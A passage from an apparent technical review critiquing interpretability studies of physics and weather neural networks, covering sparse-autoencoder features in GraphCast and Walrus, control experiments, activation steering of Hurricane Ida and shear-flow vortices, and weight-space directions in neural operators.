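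As with the wet and dry features in GraphCast, a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two sparse features. Combining the best positive and negative matches raised the share of variance explained from 42% to 51% on average. However, adding a second feature to a fitted regression cannot lower this share. The control replaced both features with random ones, but keeping the first feature and adding a random second one would show how much of the gain comes from the pairing.

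### Weights that look random

Patil and colleagues chose to study features partly because of an earlier negative result. *Is the end of Insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025) examined the weights of a physics-informed network for a thin gas flowing around cylinders, which the Boltzmann equation governs. The network has nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Its weights looked like random draws from a Gaussian distribution, with no evident trace of the physics.

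The published version, also called *Is the end of insight in sight?* (2025), describes the weights as close to Gaussian, with small but statistically significant departures. The weights had somewhat fewer extreme values than a Gaussian would, and the cumulative distributions differed by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers had expected something like the matrix of a numerical solver, where the non-zero entries lie in narrow bands because each grid point interacts only with its neighbours. They acknowledge that several design choices would obscure such a pattern. For example, the physics terms counted only 10% as much as the data in training, and a penalty encouraged the network to spread its computation over many weights.

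A more basic reason not to expect bands is that this network's hidden neurons don't stand for places. A solver's matrix has bands because each row stands for a place. This network receives the coordinates of one place at a time, and reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, would leave its output unchanged but destroy any bands.

A histogram of weights can also miss important structure. For example, a 100 by 100 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns a typical vector of length 1 into another of length about 1. Adding a regular pattern of +0.02 and −0.02 entries that all reinforce one another for a single input direction raises the standard deviation of the weights by only 2%, which would be invisible in a histogram. Yet the pattern alone turns a vector of length 1 in that direction into one of length 2, so the direction now dominates the layer's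 output.

In the first version of their paper, Tucny and colleagues argue that analyzing several layers together would not help, because the product of Gaussian-like matrices remains effectively random. This is true of independent random matrices, but a network's layers are trained together, so they need not be independent. If Q is a random rotation and A is any structured matrix, then a first layer Q and a second layer AQ⁻¹ can both look random, even though their product is A. The nonlinear steps between real layers complicate this, but the principle is the same.

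The two results are therefore compatible. Tucny and colleagues looked at the distribution of individual weights, while Patil and colleagues looked at what the weights together compute for particular values of x and t. A network can have weights that look random and still produce activations that follow a wave packet. But an untrained network also turns x and t into 128 smooth functions, and some of these functions, or sparse combinations of them, will probably resemble time, position or a simple gradient. Running the PhysSAE procedure on untrained copies of the six networks would show how much of the correlation comes from training.

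## Whether a feature belongs to the model, the data or the method

A sparse feature can follow a physical pattern for three reasons. The network may have learned to compute something about the pattern. The pattern may already be in the input, and the network may only pass it on. Or the autoencoder may have divided the latent state in a way that happens to fit the pattern. Distinguishing between any two of these explanations requires its own control.

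| Explanations to separate | Control | Result that would count against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training or input | Train the same autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights | An equally good feature appears |
| Input or autoencoder | Give the network artificial fields with realistic averages and smoothness but no storms or fronts | The feature appears anyway |
| Training or autoencoder | Use random directions in the autoencoder, or retrain it with other random starts and dictionary sizes | Random directions do as well, or the feature does not come back |

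These controls test where a feature comes from, not whether the forecast depends on it. A network could copy the wind unchanged from its input and still rely on it heavily.

### GraphCast with random weights

MacMillan and Ouellette ran the random-weights control on GraphCast by passing the weather data through a randomly initialised copy of the model and training a new autoencoder on its latent vectors. The new autoencoder's features also had daily and seasonal peaks, so those cycles can appear without training GraphCast. When they mapped the 20 most active features from each model, the trained model's features seemed to follow the weather much more closely, while the random model's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

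We would expect an untrained network to have features tied to fixed regions. GraphCast's inputs include latitude, longitude, surface height and whether a point is land. These never change, and an encoder with random weights will carry them into the latent state along with the other inputs.

The comparison is qualitative, since it covers 20 of 4,096 features and relies on looking at maps. A quantitative version could measure how much of each feature's variation is left once place and calendar are accounted for. If a is the feature's activation and ā is its average at the same node, hour and time of year over many years, then

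weather share = Var(a − ā) / Var(a)

A feature that marks the Sahara would score near 0, and one that follows individual storms would score near 1. Researchers could compare the scores of all the features from the two models, and could also repeat the cyclone probe on the random model. The best feature from the trained model had an F1 of 0.48. Training would explain little of that score if the best feature from the random model reached 0.40, and nearly all of it if that feature reached only 0.02.

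The choice of random weights also affects the result. A network's starting weights can differ a lot in size from its trained weights, which changes how strongly each block alters the latent state. A fairer control uses random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. In language models, networks randomized this way resembled the trained network more closely than the starting network did, so a control with starting weights may exaggerate what training added.

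### Interpretable features in untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. For 100 features per autoencoder, another language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the feature had been marked correctly in other passages. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the input with noise.

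Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with strengths z that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions but not their strengths, which remain sparse. An autoencoder can therefore find the same properties in Wx as in x. In the paper's small experiments, random layers with nonlinear steps seemed to make some inputs sparser.

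The features did differ in complexity, although the description scores did not reflect this. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens (words or parts of words) at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

How much of this applies to weather depends on the phenomenon. Tropical cyclones are rare and already stand out in the raw fields as deep lows with strong winds, so a random network could well preserve them. Moisture transport, the product of wind and humidity, is not in the input. In a similar case from chess, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, and they note that a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input. If GraphCast's atmospheric river feature really follows moisture transport,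 it should therefore be the feature that does best against the random-weights control.

### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the feature directions (frozen decoder) or the weights that determine when each feature is active (frozen encoder) at random values, or they kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (soft-frozen decoder). The rest of the autoencoder still learned from data. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters.

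| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept probe using one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe score is accuracy, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

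Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This claim is too strong because it uses the best baseline for each measure separately. In their own tests, full training gave significantly better results in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But in probe accuracy, the frozen decoder still achieves 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over chance, even though its directions were never trained.

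The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than it looks. They argue that its directions are almost certain to miss any given true feature, because they stay so close to their random starts. Yet a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. If r is the random start and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore learn a good deal about a real feature, and the fully frozen decoder is the better test.

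They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, all the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and three other types recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Cyclones, which are present at about one GraphCast node in 10,000, would be rarer than roughly two thirds of the features in this test. The absence of an autoencoder feature for a rare phenomenon, as with atmospheric blocking in GraphCast, is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

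### What carries over to physical data

The description scores do not carry over directly to weather models, because a language model can read the text that activates a feature but has no comparable way to judge a feature of the weather. The frozen decoder can still be used. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied it to continuous data in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarise a year of satellite observations as a vector for every 10-metre pixel of land, and compared each feature with maps of 20 groups of concepts such as water and cropland.

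On AlphaEarth, 88% of the sparse features matched at most one group, while the typical number in the original vector matched 12 groups. The sparse features also varied over shorter distances. An autoencoder with random directions produced both results too, so they don't show that the learned directions separated mixed concepts. The learned directions clearly improved only the reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random ones.

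Sparsity alone can make a feature look selective here. Benson and colleagues count a match when the AUROC is at least 0.65 on a sample with equal numbers of pixels inside and outside a class. For a feature that is active on a fraction q of the class and never outside it,

AUROC = 0.5 + q/2

A feature that is active on 10% of cropland and nowhere else scores only 0.55, so it counts as matching no group. Most of the sparse features matched no group. Similarly, a weather feature that is zero over most of the globe will look like a set of distinct objects on a map, whether or not the model represents the weather that way.

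The same control would be easy to run on GraphCast's cyclone feature. Among 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it, so a random dictionary is very unlikely to contain a cyclone direction by chance. If a feature from the random dictionary still scored near 0.48, that score would not be evidence for a learned direction.

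### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Large dictionaries also produce matches by chance. Suppose that a researcher compares features with enstrophy and sets a threshold that an unrelated feature would pass 1% of the time. The autoencoder for Walrus has 22,528 features. If none of them has anything to do with enstrophy, the expected number of hits is still

22,528 × 0.01 ≈ 225

A researcher who looks at the ten best will find ten impressive correlations. (More than 225 features passed the shuffling test in the Walrus study, but the steady decline of enstrophy can explain this without either chance or a real link.)

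One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, the test must pass an unrelated feature with a probability of at most 0.05/22,528, or about one in 450,000. A hundred shuffles per feature are too few to estimate probabilities much below 1%. It takes less computation to record the highest correlation among all 22,528 features in each shuffle, and count a feature as a hit only if its correlation in the unshuffled data exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. The shuffles must preserve any trend in the data, for example by swapping whole simulations instead of single time steps.

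Another remedy is to test the hits again on new simulations. Of 225 false hits, only about two would pass the 1% threshold again, provided the new simulations do not share a trend with the old ones. Retesting matters most for studies with few independent cases, such as a single flow or heatwave. GraphCast's cyclone score comes from three years of storms in every major ocean basin, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

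### Different starts and different dictionary sizes

A feature can be statistically sound and still depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights, then matched the features across each pair to maximize total similarity. They counted a matched feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

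The share of features unique to one autoencoder fell only slowly as more were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the feature paired with it in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. TopK autoencoders, the type researchers have mostly used on GraphCast and Walrus, depended more on the random initialization than those with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less.

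Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared:

p = (number of other autoencoders with a matching feature) / 95

About 52% of features were stable (p ≥ 0.95) and 10% were unstable (p ≤ 0.05). The unstable features contributed much less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, though descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore distinguishes trained from random networks in a case where interpretability scores do not, and measuring it requires no labels. Researchers could apply the same test to trained and untrained copies of GraphCast.

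Unstable features can still reflect something real. For example, a network needs at least two directions to represent local time. One autoencoder might divide the plane they span into three features at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another might have features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. None of these would count as a match, because the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even though both sets of features lie in the same plane.

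Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed another 20 in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features also described another's unstable features well. This is weaker evidence than the artificial data, because the unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size contains, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length.

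Dictionary size changes the features in another way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from large autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others were more specific or combined versions of features it already had. A small dictionary might describe a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for blue squares. The larger dictionary then needs fewer active features, so training for sparsity favours such combinations. When Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

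Something similar may happen to cyclones in GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette found that dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features gave better single cyclone features than larger dictionaries did, and suggest that the larger ones may split cyclones by region, with separate features for hurricanes and typhoons. If so, the number of cyclone features depends on the size of the dictionary, and there is no reason to treat any one number as a property of GraphCast itself.

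The evidence therefore does not fully support the statement "GraphCast has a cyclone feature." MacMillan and Ouellette showed that one autoencoder, with a particular size and random start, learned a direction that identifies cyclones fairly well. Liu and colleagues' five autoencoders make it likely that such a direction usually appears, although some versions of it match cyclones much better than others. To attribute the direction to GraphCast, researchers would also need to show that the directions from different autoencoders nearly coincide or span the same subspace. To attribute it to training, they would need to show that a GraphCast with random weights yields nothing comparable. The features locked to GraphCast's mesh would probably pass the first test and fail the second, because an untrained copy has the same mesh.

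## Changing the internal state to test whether the output depends on it

A feature can have no effect on the forecast even if it comes from training, reappears in every autoencoder and closely matches a physical quantity. To test whether the forecast depends on a feature, researchers change the latent state partway through a forecast, run the rest of the network, and compare the result with the unchanged forecast.

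### Two ways to change a latent state

Fear and colleagues steered Walrus with a difference of means. They took two groups of shear-flow simulations, one with vortices and one with smooth (laminar) flow, and recorded the latent state after the last of the 40 blocks. After standardising the numbers, they averaged each group and subtracted:

Δ = (average state with vortices) − (average state without)

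During a forecast they add a multiple of Δ to the latent state h, then rescale the sum to the original length of h:

h′ = h + β‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The paper prints both lengths squared. With unsquared lengths, as here, β is the length of the push divided by the length of the state. If Δ is at right angles to h, a β of 0.3 turns the state by 17 degrees and a β of 1 turns it by 45. A negative β subtracts the direction. The paper applies the push at every token and every rollout step.

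The experiments used Δ in two forms. The full form has a separate vector for each token, so it contains a map as well as a direction. The averaged form is the mean of those vectors over the tokens, and the same mean vector is added everywhere. Only the averaged form is a direction in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis.

MacMillan and Ouellette instead rescaled one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Their autoencoder reconstructs a latent vector v imperfectly as v̂, so replacing v with v̂ would alter the forecast even without any steering. To avoid this, they split the vector into two parts,

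v = v̂ + (v − v̂)

multiply one feature's activation α_f by 1 + γ inside v̂, and add the error v − v̂ back unchanged. Everything else cancels, which leaves

v′ = v + γ α_f w_f

where w_f is the feature's direction. A γ of 0.1 makes the feature 10% stronger, and a γ of −1 would remove it. Where the feature is inactive, α_f is zero and the state stays the same. Rescaling can therefore strengthen a storm but can't start one over calm ocean, whereas the push in Walrus acts on every token, whatever the flow there.

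### Vortices, diffusion and speed in Walrus

Fear and colleagues first subtracted the vortex direction from a flow with two prominent vortices. As they raised the strength from 0.3 to 1.0, the vortices faded and the flow became smooth and parallel. They recognised that the vortices might have faded only because the intervention pushed the predicted changes towards zero. Walrus predicts the change from one snapshot to the next, so predicting no change would leave the flow in its smooth initial state.

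They therefore ran a harder test, adding the direction to a laminar flow. Low strengths produced slight disturbances, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. Shrinking the predicted changes can't create a vortex, so it doesn't explain this result, though it could still explain some of the suppression.

The two groups of simulations also differed in their combinations of Reynolds and Schmidt numbers and in their starting flows. The vortex group covers 18 combinations and the laminar group covers ten. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, for instance, the vortex group includes a Schmidt number of 0.5 and the laminar group a Schmidt number of 1. The dye doesn't affect the velocity, so two such simulations must have started from different flows. So Δ also includes the average difference between the starting arrangements.

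For diffusion, Fear and colleagues list one simulation on each side of the comparison. Both have a Reynolds number of 50,000, but the dye spreads 50 times as readily in one as in the other. Adding the resulting direction blurred the edges of the dye, and subtracting it sharpened them. Adding it also widened the areas of low pressure and smoothed the velocity. Changing only the dye's diffusivity would leave velocity and pressure unchanged, so these effects are evidence against labelling the direction "diffusion". It seems to control the smoothness of the flow in general. Fear and colleagues, however, regard such coordinated changes as an encouraging sign that steering is physically self-consistent.

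The speed comparison was the best matched, because Fear and colleagues drew both groups from the same ten sets of simulations, sampling every time step for the slow group and every second step for the fast one. Adding the direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. But sampling every second step also roughly doubles the change Walrus has to predict, so the direction may do little more than enlarge the predicted changes. A researcher could check this by multiplying Walrus's predicted changes by a constant, without changing the latent state, and comparing the resulting forecast with the one produced by adding the direction.

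### Transfer to other systems

Fear and colleagues then used the directions from shear flow in three other systems from The Well. One is a fluid heated from below, which develops convection. Another is a mixture of gases without viscosity, in which shock waves form. The last is the Gray–Scott system, in which two chemicals react and diffuse. It has no flow and so no fluid vortices, but depending on its settings it forms spirals, mazes or moving spots called gliders.

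| System | Direction | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | vortex, averaged | convection starts earlier and grows larger | convection weakens |
| Convection | vortex, full | convection strengthens, with large pressure zones | convection also strengthens, with the pressure zones inverted |
| Gases | vortex, averaged | more and larger rotating features, especially at shocks | fewer and smaller ones |
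| Gases | speed, averaged | shocks move faster, and some rotating features appear | shocks move more slowly |
| Gray–Scott | vortex, averaged | gliders turn into spirals | not described |

They suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling that applies across systems. The chemical result is the most surprising, because the vortex direction can't act there by changing a velocity. But the Gray–Scott system also forms spirals on its own under other settings, and many kinds of disturbance might turn gliders into a different pattern. The speed direction also created rotating features in the gases, so this effect isn't specific to the vortex direction. Fear and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much the effects depend on the vortex direction in particular.

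### The inverted pressure field

Fear and colleagues also subtracted the full Δ, a vortex direction, from a laminar flow, which has no vortices to remove. At a strength of 0.2, this caused large pressure changes opposite to those from adding it, and one velocity component also changed sign. They note that removing vorticity should have flattened the pressure field instead of inverting it. The averaged direction did not cause this inversion, but the vortices it induced were smaller and less well formed, even at a strength of 0.7.

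The map inside the full Δ offers an explanation. Adding it disturbs the flow in particular places, and an unstable flow amplifies small disturbances of either sign. For a regular wave, reversing the sign only moves the disturbance by half a wavelength:

−sin(x) = sin(x + π)

This would produce mirrored fields in shear flow, and it would explain why adding and subtracting the full Δ both strengthened convection. Fear and colleagues also observed that a flow close to the vortex regime needs only a small push, which fits this explanation. If it is right, Walrus simulates the vortex's growth, and Δ supplies a push that need not represent vorticity. The explanation only works while the disturbance is small, because a mature vortex has low pressure at its centre whichever way it turns.

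Flows far from the vortex regime need much stronger steering. If a vortex does appear, the pressure and one velocity component are completely distorted by then. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus adds a valid disturbance and then simulates it correctly, simulates altered but consistent physics, or just makes the output look more like a vortex.

Researchers judged these results largely by looking at images, but simulated flows allow stricter tests. One is to check whether ∇·u stays at zero, and another is to track enstrophy, which can only fall in this two-dimensional flow unless an outside force acts. A smooth shear layer can roll up into vortices without breaking this rule because it already contains the vorticity. If enstrophy rose during a steered forecast, the intervention would have added vorticity that no process in the fluid could supply.

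### Hurricane Ida at seven strengths

MacMillan and Ouellette had found that feature 3243 in GraphCast follows tropical cyclones. To test its effect, they ran a ten-day, 40-step forecast from 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. At every step they rescaled the feature after block 8, with γ set to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5.

The storm's strength changed monotonically with γ. Amplifying the feature raised the maximum wind and lowered the minimum sea-level pressure, and weakening it did the opposite. In six of the seven forecasts, the storm kept roughly the same path and died down after reaching land. At the highest setting, it grew into a runaway, unphysical storm. MacMillan and Ouellette write that all the other cyclones they tested responded similarly, but they give details only for Ida.

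Each forecast becomes the next input, so small effects can compound. Suppose that each step strengthens the storm by a fraction equal to a tenth of γ, the relative change in the feature. After 40 steps, the storm would be 1.005⁴⁰, or about 1.2, times as strong for a γ of 0.05, 1.5 times as strong for 0.1 and 7 times as strong for 0.5. Real storms don't grow this regularly, but repeated amplification can produce a runaway storm even if the effect of a single step is reasonable. Measuring the change after one step would separate the feature's direct effect from this feedback.

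### Checking the balance of the steered storm

MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered forecasts obeyed three physical relations. The first is hydrostatic balance. For a layer of air between a lower pressure level 1 and an upper level 2, it requires

T = g(Z₂ − Z₁) / (R ln(p₁/p₂))

where R is 287 in standard units and T is the mean virtual temperature, a temperature adjusted for moisture. The test compares this value of T with the temperature that GraphCast outputs. The match need not be perfect, because ERA5 itself can be off by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa.

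The conservation of mass requires vertical motion to compensate for air that spreads out horizontally:

∇·v + ∂w/∂p = 0

Here v is the horizontal wind and w is the vertical motion, measured as the rate at which the pressure of the moving air changes. Both relations largely held in the steered forecasts. However, MacMillan and Ouellette measured departures from them as root-mean-square errors, and an average over a wide area can hide a large error in a small storm.

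The gradient-wind check looks at the storm itself. Air circling the eye needs an inward force to keep it on its curved path, and the slope of the pressure surface supplies it:

g × (slope of Z) = v²/r + fv

where v is now the speed of the wind around the eye and r the distance from it. Take a wind of 40 m/s at a radius of 100 km, with f equal to 0.00005 per second. The right side is 1,600/100,000 + 0.00005 × 40 = 0.018. Dividing by 9.8 gives a slope of about 0.0018, so the pressure surface must rise by about 1.8 m per kilometre away from the eye. At 44 m/s the slope must be 2.2 m per kilometre, so 10% more wind needs about 20% more slope.

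MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind that the slope in each altered forecast should produce and compared it with the forecast wind. The two agreed well at intermediate values of γ, so the storms in those forecasts are physically consistent. Fear and colleagues could not show this for Walrus.

But the checks don't show that feature 3243 represents a cyclone, because amplifying a feature that represents strong vorticity could also produce a stronger, balanced storm. Rainfall would be a useful test, because the three relations hardly constrain it. If the feature represents cyclones, amplifying it should change the amount and pattern of rain the way they change when cyclones strengthen.

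### From successful steering to a claim about use

The argument from these experiments is short: steering works, so the model uses this concept. It needs several premises:

1. The direction represents the concept, and not something else that differed between the examples.
2. Moving the state along the direction changes the output as the concept would lead us to expect.
3. Equally large changes in other directions do not have the same effect.
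4. The altered state is similar to states that occur in normal forecasts, so the later blocks process it in their usual way.
5. In normal forecasts, the state varies along this direction and the later blocks respond to the variation.

Steering directly tests only whether the output changes as expected. The Ida experiment also supports some of the other premises. The feature rises and falls with real storms, and changing its activation by 5% probably keeps the state within its normal range, so the response to this small change is better evidence that the model uses the feature than the dramatic effect of a 50% change. For Walrus, steering strengths of 0.3 to 0.5 turn the state by up to 27 degrees, and Fear and colleagues don't compare this angle with the natural difference between laminar and vortex states.

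*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this comparison for language models. It tests whether a steering vector still works when scaled down to the size of a naturally occurring change. It also replaces the vector with others of the same length, including random vectors and vectors from other tasks. Vectors from other tasks are the more demanding control, because a random vector in a large space may barely change anything the later layers respond to. For Walrus, a researcher could compare the vortex direction with diffusion and speed directions of the same length.

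**Later blocks may repair the state.** Researchers have found that later layers of a language model can partly compensate for a disabled earlier layer. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility for GraphCast, and say they cannot tell whether the balanced storms reflect the model's concept of a cyclone or its ability to repair itself. They changed the state with eight blocks and the decoder still to run. GraphCast has learned from ERA5 to output balanced winds, so these later stages might turn many kinds of altered state into a balanced storm.

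Repair would also make negative results harder to interpret, because a feature could matter and still leave the forecast unchanged when a researcher removes it. To measure repair, a researcher could track the size of the change after each later block,

d(i) = ‖v′(i) − v(i)‖

and see whether it shrinks between block 8 and block 16. Rescaling a cyclone feature after block 16 would be another test, since only the decoder follows. If that storm is out of balance while the one altered at block 8 is not, the later blocks must supply the balance.

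**The direction may change many properties at once.** The diffusion direction in Walrus altered velocity and pressure, and the speed direction created rotation. Fear and colleagues reply that the fields change together in a consistent way, and that the effects appear where a physicist would expect them, such as vortices along shock fronts. This is reasonable, because some properties have to change together. A vortex, for example, should have low pressure at its centre. The controls should therefore test whether the side effects are the ones physics requires.

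A researcher could do this with matched simulations, running the numerical solver twice from the same initial flow, changing only the dye's diffusivity, and computing Δ from many such pairs. The second simulation in each pair would also show what a correctly steered forecast should look like, so the researcher could measure the forecast's error instead of judging an image by eye.

Even if steering changed a forecast exactly as intended, other directions could have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common steering methods don't address whether their directions are unique. If the later layers are insensitive to a change n, adding Δ or Δ + n to the internal state has the same effect on the output. Steering may also need more than one direction. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) steered a video model's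 internal representation of the direction of motion and measured the result with a probe not used in the steering. The average error was 83 degrees without steering, above 50 with one to five directions, and 12 with 20.

**Steering at the last block may only edit the output.** In Walrus, only the decoder comes after block 40, so within a single step, steering there indirectly edits the predicted change. Fear and colleagues chose this block because they expected it to contain the most abstract representations, but they say somewhat earlier blocks might work as well and leave this for later study. Over a rollout, all 40 blocks process the edited flow at the next step, so the vortex may grow partly through the model's own dynamics. But the steering continues throughout the rollout, so the forecasts don't show how much of the vortex comes from the continued steering. If the vortex survived after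 the steering stopped, Walrus would be simulating it.

Steering Walrus at earlier blocks, one at a time, would also help by showing whether the vortex direction has an effect while the network is still computing the flow, or only just before the decoder. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) did a similar test on a video model, inserting the same vector at one layer at a time to change whether the model rated an event as physically impossible. The vector changed the rating when inserted in a middle zone or in earlier layers, but never when inserted at any of layers 6 to 11.

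A change in the output is also weaker evidence when researchers choose the direction for its effect on the output. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a generative model of particle physics, derives its directions from gradients of the model's output. This is a sensible way to control a model, but it makes a change in the output much less surprising.

Steering can be scored by how often it produces the intended change. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steered video generators towards showing a ball rolling right, using only random seeds for which the ball otherwise rolled left. The score was the share of videos in which the ball's direction flipped, with steering towards the left as a negative control. The method changed the ball's direction in all three models tested. An equivalent test for Walrus would start from a fixed set of laminar flows, define a vortex numerically,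 and measure the share of flows that develop one when steered with the vortex direction and with each control.

### Shifting the timing of a wake

Hu and colleagues used their pairs of oscillating sparse features to correct forecasts of flow past a cylinder. Over a long forecast, a graph network may predict vortices of the right shape at slightly the wrong times. If a and b are the strengths of the two features in a pair, then

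a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ

b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

moves the oscillation forward by the angle φ without changing its size. They let φ vary slowly over time and applied the rotation to the main spatial patterns of each feature. They then fitted the rotations to bring the velocity as close as possible to a target, which was the network's own forecast shifted by eight frames, or about a third of a cycle.

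Rotating the sparse features closed 35.0% of the gap in squared error in the wake, compared with 26.1% over the whole flow. Hu and colleagues chose the number of pairs and one other setting on the same simulation they used for the final score. This matters little for the comparison with principal components, because even the worst setting for sparse features closed more of the gap (21.3%) than the best setting for principal components.

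The error is still large. It fell from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the root-mean-square target velocity. Squared error is also a poor measure of timing. The mean squared difference between a sine wave and a copy shifted by a third of a cycle is three times the wave's mean square. Replacing the wave with a flat line reduces that difference to the mean square itself, so suppressing the oscillation altogether would close 67% of the gap without correcting the timing. Correlation with the target is harder to improve this way, and it rose from about 0.34 to 0.47.

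Hu and colleagues also tried simpler changes to ten features, which they fitted to the same task:

| Change to the features | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Rotate pairs | 26.1% |
| Add a constant | 0.0% |
| Multiply by a constant | −118.6% |
| Hold at a constant value | −494.1% |

They conclude that fixed changes do not work for systems that vary over time. A constant factor does make an oscillation larger or smaller without shifting its timing. But multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so a well-fitted factor should never score much below 0%. A score of −118.6% suggests that the fitting went wrong, which makes the comparison less convincing. The Ida experiment also shows that a fixed factor can work well when the goal is to change a storm's strength rather than its timing.

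The rotation acts on the last latent vectors before the decoder, as in Walrus. Hu and colleagues fitted it directly to the desired output, and they show that the decoder turns rotated features into a partly shifted flow. The experiment tested whether changing the features can control the output. It doesn't show that the network uses these features to track the shedding cycle when it computes a forecast.

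### Directions in the weights

A researcher can also change the network's weights, which alters the computation itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space*, did this for neural operators. They trained a network on several values of a physical property, such as viscosity, then made two copies and trained one further on a low value and the other on a high value. If θ_low and θ_high are the weights of these two experts, the method builds a new network with weights

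θ(c) = ((1 − c)/2) θ_low + ((1 + c)/2) θ_high

At c = −1 the new weights are those of the low expert, at c = 1 those of the high expert, and at c = 0 the average of the two. Values of c below −1 or above 1 extrapolate beyond the experts. In the reaction–diffusion system, for example, the experts have diffusivities of 0.0008 and 0.0012. A diffusivity of 0.0014 corresponds to c = 2, so the new weights are 1.5 times those of the high expert minus half those of the low expert.

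Wang and colleagues measured errors against numerical solutions for values outside the range of the two experts. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the physical value and the c that worked best.

| System | Property varied | Error of shared network | Error of averaged experts | Error with chosen c | Reduction from shared network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
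| Reaction–diffusion | diffusivity | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.086 | 54.2% | 1.00 |
| Two-dimensional flow | viscosity | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.338 | 42.8% | 0.99 |
| Dam break | initial water height | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.406 | 13.8% | 0.79 |

For reaction–diffusion, they calculated c directly from the diffusivity. Reversing the sign of c made the error 3.91 times as large as with the correct sign, so the improvement depends on moving in the right direction along the line. This is a strong result for prediction because the network was not trained on the new values and the error is measured against known solutions.

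The dam break result is less clear. Wang and colleagues chose c by comparing candidates with the first four frames of each simulation. Even for the two water heights used to train the experts, the chosen values averaged 1.5 in absolute value, the limit of the range they searched. If c were simply the physical coordinate, its absolute value at those heights would have been 1.

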